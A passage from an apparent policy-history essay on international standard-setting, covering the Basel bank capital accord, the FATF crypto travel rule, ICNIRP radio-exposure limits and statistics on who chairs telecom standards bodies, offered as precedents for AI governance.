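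The Bank hoped that the proposal would provide a basis for other countries, "notably Japan". Although it had supplied the chair of the Basel Committee for twelve years, it chose to settle the main points outside the committee. The deal still used the committee's work, as the notice credits two years of discussion in the Basel Committee, which it calls the Cooke Committee. Amrein, however, writes that the deal bypassed that work.

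The American agencies were less united than a joint announcement suggested. In a footnote, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation disagreed with weighting government bonds by maturity. *US foreign policy and the governance of finance*, a study based on archives, argues that such divisions keep the United States from acting as a single lead negotiator, so American officials have to agree at home as well as abroad.

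### The two texts side by side

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision published its own draft in December 1987 and the final accord, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards*, in July 1988.

| | Joint proposal, January 1987 | Basel accord, July 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk weights | 0, 10, 25, 50 and 100% | 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100% |
| Bonds of the bank's own government | 10% up to one year, 25% beyond | 0%, or a low weight if the national supervisor prefers |
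| Loans to other banks | 25% up to one year, 100% beyond | 20% up to one year; beyond that, 20% for banks in the OECD group of mostly rich countries and 100% for others |
| Home loans | 100%, under "all other assets" | 50% |
| Company loans | 100% | 100% |
| Undrawn loan commitments, share counted | 10, 25 or 50%, rising with maturity | None up to one year, 50% beyond |
| Main measure of capital | "Primary capital": equity, retained profits and general provisions, plus a limited amount of preferred shares and perpetual debt | Tier 1 (equity and disclosed reserves), plus no more than the same amount of tier 2 |
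| Ordinary subordinated debt, which is repaid after other debts | Left out of primary capital | Tier 2, up to half of tier 1 |
| Unrealised gains on shares | Left out of primary capital | Tier 2, at 45% of their value |
| Minimum ratio | To be set and published later | 8%, at least half of it tier 1, by the end of 1992 |

The accord has the same structure as the joint proposal, with five weights that depend mainly on who owes the money, full weight for company loans, and conversion factors that turn off-balance-sheet promises into loan equivalents. The committee traced the conversion factors to its own report of March 1986, so at least one feature in both texts came from Basel. The 20 per cent weight for claims on banks matches the European ratio of the late 1970s, not the Anglo-American 25 per cent. The match may be a coincidence, since 20 is a round number.

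Individual countries were responsible for most of the other differences. Japan obtained the clause on shares. Japanese banks had large shareholdings, bought long before, that had risen enormously in value. Their supervisors already let them count 70 per cent of the unrealised gains as capital, which allowed Japan to follow the international trend without making its banks raise money. The American and especially the British negotiators objected because their own banks could not do the same. Meanwhile, American authorities postponed licences for several Japanese banks, and American and British officials publicly urged Japan to join. In September 1987 the three countries settled on 45 per cent.

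The accord expresses the same number as a 55 per cent discount on the gains and justifies it by the volatility of share prices and the tax due on a sale. Blom, drawing on the political scientist Hyoung-kyu Chey's study of the Japanese side, shows that the figure was a compromise between what Tokyo wanted and what London would accept. Someone reading only the published text would take it for a technical estimate.

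The Germans wanted a stricter definition of capital. They lost on the main point, since tier 2 allows a long list of weaker items. According to a footnote, one unnamed member, presumably Germany, believed capital should consist of core elements alone and would keep pressing for this. According to a footnote on property loans, one member, possibly the same one, wanted the lower weight to apply to other mortgages too, provided the loan stayed under 60 per cent of the property's value. German law set the same limit for loans that backed mortgage bonds, so Germany is again the most likely candidate.

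France had accumulated large reserves against its banks' Latin American loans and got such reserves counted as tier 2 capital, subject to a possible cap. It also won equal treatment for banks throughout the OECD group. The December 1987 draft had offered two ways to treat foreign borrowers. Supervisors could separate domestic claims from all foreign ones, or separate a group of creditworthy countries from the rest. Seven of the committee's members belonged to the European Community and were committed to treating one another's governments and banks alike. The committee gave this commitment as the most important argument for the country group. Countries outside the group had no seat on the committee, and long-term loans to their banks kept the full risk weight.

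The United States and Britain also won concessions. Late in the process, the United States got one kind of preferred share moved into tier 1. Britain, whose supervisors regarded subordinated debt as comparable to equity, got it back into tier 2. Smaller members gained less. Markus Lusser of the Swiss National Bank complained that the earlier deals could damage the willingness to cooperate, though the hidden reserves that Swiss banks relied on did get into tier 2.

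### One balance sheet under both rules

A small hypothetical bank shows how much these changes mattered. It has assets of 1,000 (all figures are in millions of any currency). It records the shares it owns at their purchase price of 40, but they would now sell for 60.

| Asset | Amount | Weight, 1987 | Weighted, 1987 | Weight, 1988 | Weighted, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 20 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
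| Own-government bonds, over one year | 100 | 25% | 25 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to banks, under one year | 200 | 25% | 50 | 20% | 40 |
| Home loans | 280 | 100% | 280 | 50% | 140 |
| Company loans | 360 | 100% | 360 | 100% | 360 |
| Company shares | 40 | 100% | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 755 | | 580 |

The bank has 30 of equity and disclosed reserves, 4 of general provisions against losses it can't yet identify, and 8 of ordinary subordinated debt. Under the 1987 proposal, its primary capital is 30 + 4 = 34, and its ratio is 34 ÷ 755, or 4.5 per cent. Under the accord, it may also count the subordinated debt and 9 more, which is 45 per cent of the 20 it has gained on its shares. Its capital is then 30 + 4 + 8 + 9 = 51, and its ratio is 51 ÷ 580, or 8.8 per cent, which is enough to pass.

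The bank has not become twice as safe, because the two ratios measure different things. If only the weights had changed, its ratio would have risen to 34 ÷ 580, or 5.9 per cent, and four fifths of that improvement comes from the lower weight for home loans. The wider definition of capital adds the remaining 2.9 points. Without the Japanese clause, the ratio would be 42 ÷ 580, or 7.2 per cent, and the bank would miss the minimum. At the 70 per cent that Japan originally wanted, the ratio would be 9.7 per cent. The clause also made a bank's capital depend on the stock market, as Japanese banks discovered when Tokyo share prices collapsed in 1990.

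The example makes the accord look a little better than it was, because the supervisors of 1987 also meant to look at a broader measure of total capital, including items such as subordinated debt. It also leaves out off-balance-sheet business. But it shows why a country might accept another's method and still fight over the definitions, since a small change to what counts as capital can help a bank as much as raising new money.

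The committee's minimum moved in the same direction. Amrein, citing Drach's archival work, reports that suggestions for the total ratio were 10 per cent in 1985 and 9 per cent in 1987, before the members settled on 8. Goodhart thought that 8 per cent "emerged naturally", because most banks already had between 7 and 10 per cent. French and Japanese banks were weak in the committee's calculations. The agenda-setting model predicts roughly this pattern, in which a committee that needs everyone's consent lowers its minimum towards what the weakest members can manage.

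### The chair or the threat

Historians and political scientists have explained the accord in several ways, some of which fit the sequence of events less well than others. Kapstein credited a combination of changes in the banking market, knowledge that the supervisors had come to share, and leadership by powerful states. The Bank for International Settlements, which houses the committee, gives a more harmonious account in its *History of the Basel Committee*, where members alarmed by falling capital ratios reached a broad consensus on weighting risk.

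Shared knowledge can explain why the accord uses risk weights, but it explains less of the timing. The supervisors had the concept, several worked examples and a mandate by 1984, and most of the technical framework by the spring of 1986, yet they agreed on nothing binding. Eleven months after the Anglo-American announcement, they had a full draft. The main change in between was the prospect that the world's two leading financial centres would judge every bank by their own common rule.

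Oatley and Nabors put that prospect at the centre of their account. They argue that American politicians wanted to punish their banks without putting them at a disadvantage, so they used market power to impose the same costs on foreign competitors. The treatment of the Japanese licences supports this, as does the fact that Japan's Ministry of Finance negotiated even though it did not believe that Japanese banks needed more capital.

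The evidence for the threat lies more in officials' conduct than in the documents. The joint proposal contains no clause that would shut out foreign banks, and the two governments merely "hope" that others will follow. Blom infers the threat from the licences, official statements and interviews, but doubts how far it succeeded. In off-the-record interviews from the 1990s, people involved contradicted the claim that the United States had managed to push the costs onto its competitors. With 45 per cent of their share gains counted as capital, Japanese banks could reach 8 per cent in the boom years, so Japan, the main target, got a rule it could accept. The threat probably explains why Japan and the others negotiated seriously in 1987, but it explains much less about the terms they agreed to.

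The case that the chair was decisive is weaker. If it had been, the committee should have produced a text on British lines between 1984 and 1986, when Cooke had the widest powers any Basel chair had held up to then. Instead, the breakthrough came when his own institution went outside the committee. Britain also had only mixed success in getting what it wanted afterwards. The accord has a published minimum and a lower weight for banks' home loans, neither of which was in the 1980 paper, and the British lost part of the argument over Japanese shares.

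However, Cooke's committee did much of the preparation for the accord by comparing national definitions, calculating ratios bank by bank and settling how to convert off-balance-sheet items. The Bank of England also supplied two of the committee's secretaries, and Drach describes both chairmen as influential in their own right. From 1979 the committee held large international conferences, which Cooke described as a way of making supervisors feel part of a "family", and a Dutch member proposed using the 1988 meeting in Tokyo to win support for the accord outside the committee. These meetings may have helped the accord spread after 1988. The European Community mostly translated it into its own directives in 1989, despite having worked on its own ratio for a decade.

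The members were not free to act as they chose, either. Drach found that central bank governors briefed them at home and put considerable pressure on the capital negotiations. This case fits Verdier's doubts about regulators' freedom better than Slaughter's hopes. The British template spread because it suited American needs when Washington was looking for a method, and the shared officials made it easier for everyone else to accept. The United States itself adopted later Basel rules reluctantly.

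### The travel rule

The FATF's rule on cryptocurrency looks at first like stronger evidence of a chair's power. The Federal Reserve and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that polices money laundering, issued the American "travel rule", which has applied to banks and money transmitters since 1996. When one of these firms sends on a payment of $3,000 or more, it must pass along the customer's name, address and account number, the amount and the date, and any details it holds about the recipient. This lets investigators follow the money from one firm to the next.

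FinCEN decided in 2013 that businesses exchanging virtual currency for customers are money transmitters. On 9 May 2019 it published guidance stating that the travel rule covers their transfers. FinCEN presented this as a summary of existing law, but many exchanges had not been sending the information the rule requires.

Six weeks later, on 21 June 2019, the FATF met in Orlando and adopted an Interpretive Note to its Recommendation 15. The note requires countries to make crypto exchanges collect the names of sender and recipient and pass them to the exchange at the other end. The rule was similar to the text that the US Treasury's agency had published. The FATF's president that year, Marshall Billingslea, was an assistant secretary at the Treasury and had made virtual currencies a priority.

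FinCEN's guidance cannot have been the template for the FATF's travel rule on virtual assets, because the FATF's draft came first. The FATF brought virtual assets under its recommendations in October 2018. In February 2019, before FinCEN's guidance appeared, it published a nearly complete draft of the Interpretive Note and left only the travel rule clause open for industry comment. It took the requirement from its own rule for bank transfers, now Recommendation 16, which it first adopted in October 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks. That rule was modelled on the kind of requirement American banks already had. If American officials exported the travel rule, they did most of it in 2001, eighteen years before the Orlando meeting.

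The thresholds are also evidence that the FATF did not simply copy the American rule, which starts at $3,000. The FATF lets countries set a threshold no higher than 1,000 dollars or euros, as it does for bank transfers. Below the threshold, exchanges should still send names and account numbers, though they need not check them. The United States thus presided over the adoption of a standard stricter than its own law. The European Union went further and abolished the threshold for transfers between crypto firms, with effect from the end of 2024.

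Billingslea's presidency may still have affected the speed of the work and its place on the agenda. But the G20 leaders had already promised, in December 2018, to regulate crypto-assets in line with FATF standards, so he was pursuing a goal that the largest governments supported.

On 1 July 2019 Xiangmin Liu of the People's Bank of China became FATF president for a year. Beijing had closed its domestic crypto exchanges in 2017 and did not want to license them. If presidents steered the FATF towards their home rules, its text should have moved from regulation towards prohibition under Liu, but it did not. During his term the FATF added virtual assets to the method its inspectors use, and it reviewed the new standard after twelve months. By then 35 of the 54 reporting jurisdictions said they had put the standard into effect, 32 by regulating exchanges and 3 by banning them. The FATF saw no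 clear need to amend the text.

This is only moderate evidence against a strong version of the chair theory. The standard already allowed a country to ban the business outright, so China could comply without changing its own policy or anyone else's. Liu had little to gain by reopening a text that the members had just agreed by consensus.

Jurisdictions adopted the travel rule slowly. In the FATF's survey of June 2025, 85 of the 117 jurisdictions that had not prohibited crypto firms, or 73 per cent, had passed travel-rule legislation, up from 65 of 94 a year earlier. Many of those with a law had yet to enforce it. By 2025 the FATF had had several presidents from different countries, and its inspections and public lists of weak performers had continued under all of them. These inspections and lists are a more plausible cause of the growth than anything a single president did.

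### What archives can and cannot show

Dates are the most reliable information in the documents, and in both cases checking them corrected a plausible but mistaken account. Cooke chaired the Basel Committee and the accord resembled a British method, but those facts alone would lead a reader to give him too much credit. Dating the travel rule to May 2019 would place its origin almost two decades too late.

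Authorship is harder to establish. The published accord attributes its dissenting footnotes to "one member country", and identifying that country takes minutes, memoirs or an educated guess. Even minutes mostly record the positions people took in meetings. Drach could find biographies for only 50 of the 127 people who attended the Basel Committee between 1975 and 1987. These covered all the French delegates and almost none of the Japanese. An account of who influenced whom will therefore lean towards the countries whose officials left the best records. Authorship is even harder to trace at the FATF, which publishes the outcomes of its plenary meetings but not the minutes.

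Evidence of motive comes mostly from private papers, whose writers had their own interests. The Bank of England publicly explained the 1987 deal as a response to banks that wanted equal treatment across borders. Blom suggests that hesitation about harmonised European rules may also have contributed. If so, the Bank preferred an agreement with Washington to one with Brussels. The Bank could have had both motives, but an official notice would mention only the first.

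Historians cannot learn from any archive what accord a Dutch or Japanese chair would have produced, so they can only look for a comparison. The Basel Committee offers a poor one because two Bank of England officials chaired it in succession from its first meeting until after the accord was agreed, and the chair's nationality therefore never changed while the capital rules were being written. The FATF changed its president midway through its work on cryptocurrency, but the outgoing and incoming presidents' countries did not seriously disagree over the text.

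## A contested case: radio exposure limits for mobile phones

Exposure limits for radio waves from mobile phones and their masts are a closer precedent for AI than the Basel bank capital rules, because scientists disagree about how much proof a regulator needs before acting. The Basel supervisors argued mostly about cost, since they all accepted that a bank with too little capital could fail. With radio waves, some scientists would set limits only against established harms, mainly heating at these frequencies. Others want a margin for unproven harms, such as cancer after decades of use. Most countries base their limits on established harm alone, and critics object that a small circle of scientists settled the matter by sitting on several panels at once.

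The International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) writes the most widely used exposure limits. Its members are scientists who serve as individuals, and Germany's federal radiation protection office hosts its secretariat. The ITU and 3GPP decide how phones connect to masts, but they leave exposure limits to others.

The body absorbs part of the radio energy that reaches it, and most of that energy turns into heat. The limits therefore restrict the specific absorption rate (SAR), the power the body absorbs per kilogram of tissue. ICNIRP treats 4 watts per kilogram (W/kg), averaged over the whole body for half an hour, as the point where harm may begin. It allows workers a tenth of that, 0.4 W/kg, and the public a fiftieth, 0.08 W/kg, so a 70-kilogram member of the public may absorb up to 5.6 watts. Based on the figures in ICNIRP's *Guidelines for Limiting Exposure to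 Electromagnetic Fields (100 kHz to 300 GHz)* (2020), the same person's metabolism produces about 70 watts at rest and more than 800 when running.

These whole-body numbers matter mainly for masts. A phone held to the ear warms a small part of the head, so ICNIRP has a separate limit of 2 W/kg, averaged over any ten grams of tissue. That is a tenth of the exposure it thinks could warm tissue inside the head by 2 °C. The United States limits phones to 1.6 W/kg, averaged over one gram.

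### Established harm or a margin for the unknown

ICNIRP based the limits in its *Guidelines for Limiting Exposure to Time-Varying Electric, Magnetic, and Electromagnetic Fields* (1998) on "only established effects", such as shocks, burns and heating. It did not consider cancer from long-term exposure established, so the limits did not take cancer into account. By 2020 ICNIRP was using the word "substantiated" instead. A reported harm now counts if other researchers have verified it, the research is of sufficient quality, and the result is consistent with current scientific understanding. ICNIRP can relax these conditions when scientists understand the mechanism well enough to expect harm, so it can accept harm from heating more easily than an effect with no known mechanism.

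Michael Repacholi, an Australian radiation scientist and ICNIRP's first chair, exposed 100 mice genetically prone to lymphoma to pulsed 900 MHz fields for up to 18 months. They developed lymphomas at twice the rate of 101 unexposed mice. The fields could hardly have warmed most of the mice, so ICNIRP wrote that something other than heat might be responsible. But it wanted other laboratories to repeat the experiment before anyone drew conclusions about health, and it did not use the result to set its limits. Two later attempts to repeat it found no such increase. A precautionary regulator might have tightened the limits in 1998 and then had to decide whether to loosen them again.

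Many health agencies take a position in between. *International and National Expert Group Evaluations* reviews opinions that about 35 expert groups and health authorities issued from 2008 to 2014. The vast majority found inadequate evidence of harm, yet almost all the recent reports advised people to reduce their exposure, such as by making fewer calls. ICNIRP took a firmer position in its 2020 guidelines, finding no evidence that extra precautions would benefit health.

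ICNIRP divides the heating threshold by 50 mainly to allow for hot weather, exertion, illness, age and errors in estimating the dose, though it also includes scientific uncertainty among its reasons. If radio waves cause cancer by some route unrelated to heat, there is no particular reason to expect a fiftieth of that threshold to be safe.

It is also unclear what the limit should be. Lennart Hardell, a Swedish oncologist, and Michael Carlberg favour the BioInitiative reports, written by some scientists as an alternative to ICNIRP's reviews. According to their *Evaluation of Mobile Phone and Cordless Phone Use and Glioma Risk* (2017), the 2012 edition put the benchmark for possible health risks at 30 to 60 microwatts per square metre. ICNIRP allows the public between 2 and 10 watts per square metre, at least 30,000 times more. The World Health Organization's *Electromagnetic Fields (300 Hz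 to 300 GHz)* (1993) reports a median exposure of around 50 microwatts per square metre in American communities, mostly from broadcasting. By the BioInitiative benchmark, perhaps half of those people were already at possible risk before mobile phones were common. The choice between the two standards of proof therefore matters far more than any later decision about safety factors.

### Where the 4 came from

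The number first appeared in a US national standard. Microwave News (1981), a trade newsletter, reported that a committee of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) had failed to reach consensus on the text at its February meeting. The chair, Saul Rosenthal, then asked a subcommittee under Bill Guy of the University of Washington to try again. ANSI published the standard in 1982, with a threshold of 4 W/kg and a limit of 0.4 W/kg.

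The threshold came from experiments in which animals changed their behaviour when exposed to about 4 W/kg under controlled conditions, according to a 1993 review by the US National Academies. In hot surroundings the threshold fell to 1 W/kg, so on a hot day it is only two and a half times the workers' limit.

In 1982, ANSI did not take the separate step of dividing by 50 for the public. The record kept by IEEE (1982), the engineers' association that later took over the standard, shows that the recommendations applied to workers and everyone else alike. The American standard gained a second tier only in 1992, according to *Update of RF Radiation Protection Standards*, a set of slides from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency.

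The International Radiation Protection Association (IRPA), a federation of professional societies, already had separate limits for the public. Its committee on non-ionising radiation became ICNIRP in 1992. The *Radiofrequency Radiation Dosimetry Handbook*, from the mid-1980s, prints IRPA's limits, which can be compared with the later ones at 900 MHz, a common mobile phone frequency. The table gives the strength of the field outside the body because absorption inside a living person is hard to measure.

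| Limit at 900 MHz, in watts per square metre | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Draft ANSI standard, February 1981 | 30 | 30 |
| IRPA, mid-1980s | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| ICNIRP, 1998 and 2020 | 22.5 | 4.5 |
| Italian decree, 1998 | – | 1, or 0.1 where people stay over four hours |

ICNIRP thus kept its predecessor's values at this frequency, and the formulas that produce them are the same from 400 to 2,000 MHz. The link from the American standard to IRPA is an inference, since the two committees may have read the same animal experiments. Several Americans served on ICNIRP while it prepared the 1998 text. ICNIRP also gave a different reason for the figure of 4 W/kg, arguing that half an hour at that level raises a resting person's temperature by about 1 °C and that harm begins above that increase.

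By 2020, modelling suggested that warming an adult by that much takes about 6 W/kg for at least an hour, but ICNIRP kept 4 W/kg as the cautious choice. It also wrote that scientists now knew enough to justify smaller safety factors, but that stable limits were worth more than small improvements. This fits Büthe and Mattli's argument that early texts become hard to change. The chair's preferences are a poor explanation, since the whole-body limits have stayed the same under several chairs since Repacholi stepped down in 1996.

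### The people and the standard of proof

In October 1990 thirteen scientists met in Ottawa to review the final draft of the WHO's monograph on radio fields. Repacholi chaired the meeting, and nine of the thirteen, including him, belonged to IRPA's committee. The group was open to other views. One member, Carl Blackman of the US Environmental Protection Agency, had reported that weak fields released calcium from chick brain cells, and another came from Kiev, then in the Soviet Union. The National Research Council's *Assessment of the Possible Health Effects of Ground Wave Emergency Network* (1993) lists Soviet limits for some broadcasting frequencies that were twelve times lower than the American ones. But neither man was among the eight who compiled the first draft, seven of whom were founding or current members of the IRPA committee.

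ICNIRP then used the monograph as part of the scientific basis for its 1998 guidelines. By that time Repacholi had moved to the WHO, where he ran the International EMF Project from its start in 1996 until 2006, while ICNIRP kept him on as chairman emeritus. In November 1998, seven months after the guidelines came out, the WHO began a drive to harmonise national limits and recommended that countries adopt ICNIRP's.

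Repacholi's two main posts were both international, so he is not quite a shared official in the sense used so far. His colleagues Jürgen Bernhardt and Alastair McKinlay fit better. Bernhardt, who followed him as chair, came from the German radiation protection office, and McKinlay, the vice-chairman, came from Britain's National Radiological Protection Board. The Board's *Advice on Limiting Exposure to Electromagnetic Fields (0–300 GHz)* (2004) summarised ICNIRP's guidelines in an appendix and dealt with further precautions separately.

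Repacholi's influence is clearest in the rules of evidence. ICNIRP cited two papers, both of which he co-wrote, for the criteria it used to judge whether a reported effect was credible. Italian ministers later asked an outside panel to assess their country's stricter rules, and the panel cited one of those papers as the version of the usual criteria adapted to electromagnetic fields. He therefore helped write the criteria, chaired the commission that applied them, ran the WHO project that promoted the result, and sat on the panel that judged Italy for departing from it. However, the criteria elaborated two well-known schemes: the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill's tests for deciding whether a statistical link is causal, and the method by which IARC, the WHO's cancer agency, classifies possible causes of cancer. Hardell and Carlberg also applied Hill's tests and still disagreed with ICNIRP.

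Later members also held several posts. Maria Feychting, a Swedish epidemiologist, belonged to ICNIRP from 2008 to 2020 and was its vice-chair for the last four years. According to her declaration of interests in *The effects of radiofrequency exposure on male fertility and adverse reproductive outcomes*, a plan for two reviews, she has also advised the WHO and sat on expert groups for the Swedish and British authorities. Sarah Loughran holds national and international posts at the same time. Verrender, Manley and colleagues list them in *Looking for Biomarkers Which May Explain Idiopathic Environmental Intolerance* (2025): she directs radiation research and advice at Australia's radiation protection agency, and serves on both ICNIRP's scientific expert group and the WHO's task group on radio fields. The Australian agency also helped pay for the WHO's review of cancer studies, according to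 *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk*, though it had no part in designing it. These declarations show that the roles overlapped, but not whether the overlap changed anyone's judgement.

### Governments that kept stricter limits

Italy is the best-documented exception. The Council of the European Union recommended ICNIRP's guidelines to member states in 1999, but Italy already had the lower limits for masts shown in the table, and in February 2001 it passed a law providing for further levels below the basic ones. After a change of government that May, three ministers set up the International Evaluation Committee, the panel on which Repacholi sat. Its five members advised Italy to align its limits fully with ICNIRP's and to encourage voluntary, low-cost precautions. They also cited trade law, since international standards help keep national rules from obstructing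 imports.

Repacholi's presence probably made little difference to that advice. Another member was Richard Doll, who had helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, and both Italy's own Higher Health Council and a scientific committee of the European Commission had already supported international limits. Italy did not follow the advice. A 2003 decree kept the lower level for places where people spend more than four hours a day. Italy raised it only in 2024, to about 0.6 watts per square metre, still far below ICNIRP's figure.

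The committee also named Switzerland and Belgium as countries with stricter limits for particular sources, such as masts. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that every EU country except Italy had accepted the Council's advice, unless Belgium followed the guidelines in general and made an exception for masts. The WHO's campaign had more success in Eastern Europe. The Czech Republic replaced its Soviet-era rules with ICNIRP's in 2001, and other governments in the region were working with the WHO to do the same.

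### The dispute over ICNIRP's membership

Hardell and Carlberg complained in 2017 that the limits were based only on heating and ignored cancer. In 2023 James Lin, an American bioengineer, similarly wrote that even the revised limits do not apply to long-term exposure at low levels. Other critics have criticized the members. In June 2020 Klaus Buchner and Michèle Rivasi, who sat in the European Parliament, published a report that accused ICNIRP of conflicts of interest and "corporate capture". Microwave News reported that they wanted to replace it with a public, fully independent panel. *The European Union assessments of radiofrequency radiation health risks* extends the charge to experts who advise the EU and the WHO. In a more measured essay, *Electromagnetic Fields 5G and Health*, John William Frank listed gaps in the research and "persistent allegations" about national regulators, and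 argued for precaution over 5G.

ICNIRP (2021) replied that Frank's accusations against its members were false and unsupported. GSMA's *EMF Exposure Guidelines* (2020) makes the usual defence that industry employs none of the members and public institutions fund the commission, but the GSMA is the mobile operators' own trade body. Rodney Croft's reply on the science carries more weight. In *5G* (2020), slides from the year he became ICNIRP's chair, he said that the commission looks for any evidence of harm, whatever the mechanism, and that a known mechanism such as heating lets it draw on more research. He added that ICNIRP had considered the cancer studies in detail and that they do not show that radio fields cause or promote cancer.

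Engineers on a separate American committee reached a similar view of the threshold. IEEE's *Std C95.1-2005* (2006) reviews the animal research on nerve and brain damage, including two-year experiments, and finds no reason to move the 4 W/kg level. Other laboratories had been unable to repeat most of the effects reported at lower exposures.

Agreement between such committees is weaker evidence than it looks. *Call for consensus debate on mobile phone radiation and health* points out that ICNIRP, the IEEE's committee and the critics' own groups all choose scientists who already agree with them, so each reaches a consensus easily. According to Microwave News' *New Challenge to ICNIRP*, the critics formed another such group in 2022, which promotes precaution. If members pick colleagues who share their test for evidence, that test can last for decades, and a government that adopts the limits also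 adopts the test. A small, overlapping group can therefore settle which standard of proof applies in most of the world. But the overlap doesn't show that the standard is wrong. To show that, critics would need to find an effect at exposures below the limits that other laboratories can reproduce, or make a persuasive case for acting before anyone has found one.

The WHO's cancer agency, IARC, may yet supply some of that evidence. In 2011 it classified radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic", a category for agents with limited evidence that they cause cancer. *U.S. policy on wireless technologies and public health protection* (2025), which strongly criticizes the current limits, reports that IARC's advisers gave a new evaluation high priority in 2019 and again in 2024 because of later studies of people and animals. By the end of 2025 the agency had not set a date for it. IARC judges whether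 something can cause cancer but leaves others to decide how much exposure is safe, so even a stronger classification would not produce a new limit. But it would make it much harder for ICNIRP to leave cancer out when setting its limits, because ICNIRP's own rule is to count any harm that other researchers have verified.

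## Counts: who holds the leadership posts, and does it matter

Historians of the Basel accord had no change of chair to learn from, but statisticians can study hundreds of chairs across many committees. Much of their work on standards covers telecom, where standards bodies keep attendance lists and a chair's nationality has become a political issue.

Most of the political debate concerns China. Christopher Krebs, then head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, told senators that employees of Huawei and China Mobile held key posts in the ITU and 3GPP and might steer both towards standards that favoured their own companies. Pollock and Taylor, in *Understanding China's Engagement in Technical Standards Bodies*, also argue that China seeks dominance over new technologies by taking such posts. The Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021) found China's representation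 far from disproportionate. ITIF's *America's national security concerns over China shouldn't imperil its leadership* (2023), from another Washington think tank, denied that the posts amount to power at all, though it accepted that a chair can shape the agenda and the order of speakers. These sources disagree about how many posts Chinese engineers hold and how much influence a post gives, and the data are much better on the first question.

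### Who becomes a chair

For *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, Baron and Kanevskaia (2021) collected 310,685 attendance records, from 3GPP for 1999 to early 2019 and from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's basic protocols, for 1994 to 2019. The records name 43,209 people, of whom 1,286 had chaired a working group, counting vice-chairs and convenors as chairs. The table shows where attendees and chairs lived from 2014 to 2017.

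| Place of residence | 3GPP attendees | 3GPP chairs | IETF attendees | IETF chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 34% | 59% | 25% | 30% |
| North America | 24% | 17% | 38% | 61% |
| China | 19% | 8% | 9% | 4% |
| Japan | 8% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| South Korea | 8% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Rest of the world | 7% | 5% | 19% | 4% |

If a large share of the chairs meant control, American senators would have had reason to worry about Europe in 3GPP, and other countries would have had reason to worry about North America in the IETF. Residents of China held less than half the share of chairs that their attendance would suggest, and South Koreans held even fewer relative to their attendance.

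But the table probably understates the position of Chinese companies, because the researchers inferred residence mostly from phone country codes, so a Huawei engineer living in Sweden counts as European. Counted by employer, five companies (Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm) supplied 25 per cent of 3GPP's attendees and 45 per cent of its chairs. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) also covers IEEE 802.11, the group that writes the Wi-Fi standard, and finds that the Chinese share of chairs trails the Chinese share of attendance there too. Huawei, however, had recently sent more people than any other company to each of these bodies, and like other large companies it held more than its proportional share of chairs.

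The trend also depends on the starting year. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* finds that China's leadership posts in ISO and IEC grew between five and 17 times over a few decades, but China started with very few. *Global Rivalry* reports that the number of Chinese leadership posts in the two organisations' technical bodies has not risen dramatically in recent years and may have fallen. Over the same decade, the number of committee secretariats held by China rose by nearly 70 per cent, which may matter more because secretariats have a role in drafting.

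Experience explains much of the gap between attending and chairing. The average 3GPP chair had attended their first meeting almost 13 years earlier, compared with about 8 years for the average attendee, and had been to twice as many meetings. Chairs had also recently filed about 15 important patents on average, compared with 4 for attendees. Latecomers will therefore hold few chairs at first, even if nobody discriminates against them. The Chinese share of chairs may well rise, since Huawei has hired far more people with previous experience of these bodies than any other company.

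Baron and Kanevskaia then asked whether people become chairs because of their personal attributes or their employer. For each vacancy, they compared the new chair with everyone who had attended in the preceding year. At 3GPP, an employee of one of the five leading companies had about 3.6 times the odds of becoming chair as someone at a company outside the top twenty. Among people with similar attendance and patent records, the ratio fell to about 2.1, and the companies' general involvement in standards could account for most of the remaining advantage. Each additional group meeting a person had attended in the past year raised their odds by about three quarters. At the IETF, employees of top-five companies still had an advantage after all of these adjustments.

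This comparison can still mislead if the large companies employ people who are better in ways that attendance and patents don't capture. So the researchers also followed engineers who changed employers. An engineer's talent doesn't suddenly change with a new job, so a jump in the chance of becoming chair should come from the new company. But a company may hire an engineer because it expects that person to become chair, so they also looked at mergers and spin-offs, which change people's employers for reasons that have little to do with any one engineer. Among about 250 such cases at 3GPP, joining a leading company brought no consistent advantage. Among nearly 290 at the IETF, it seemed to help, but the evidence was weak.

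3GPP's rules may explain this result, which might seem surprising because 3GPP delegates openly represent their companies while IETF participants officially speak for themselves. Members of a 3GPP working group elect their chair by secret ballot for two years, and the next chair may not come from the same region or group of companies if anybody else is available. At the IETF, senior volunteers called area directors appoint the chairs without such limits. Rotation rules like 3GPP's also make a count of chairs harder to interpret, since a region may hold a chair only because its turn has come.

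Qualcomm and Intel helped fund the research centre behind this study, though it is unclear which way this might have biased the results. The study's main limitation is that it explains who becomes a chair but does not measure what chairs do with the post. It also leaves out the rapporteurs, or editors, whom 3GPP's meeting reports list separately.

### Thirty per cent of everything

Suppose a country supplies 30 per cent of a standards body's engineers, 30 per cent of its chairs and 30 per cent of its adopted proposals. A critic could say that the chairs got the proposals adopted, while the country's delegates could say that its share of the engineers explains the other two shares. The three numbers are consistent with either explanation.

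To see why, imagine ten committees of 100 engineers each. Every engineer submits two proposals, and each committee adopts 100 of the 200 it receives. The country has 300 of the 1,000 engineers, three of the ten chairs and 300 of the 1,000 adopted proposals. Here are three ways that could happen.

| | Its engineers in each committee it chairs | Its engineers in each other committee | Its adopted proposals where it chairs | Its adopted proposals elsewhere | Success rate where it chairs | Success rate elsewhere |
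|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs make no difference | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 50% |
| Chairs favour their own country | 30 | 30 | 44 | 24 | 73% | 40% |
| The country sends bigger teams where it chairs | 44 | 24 | 44 | 24 | 50% | 50% |

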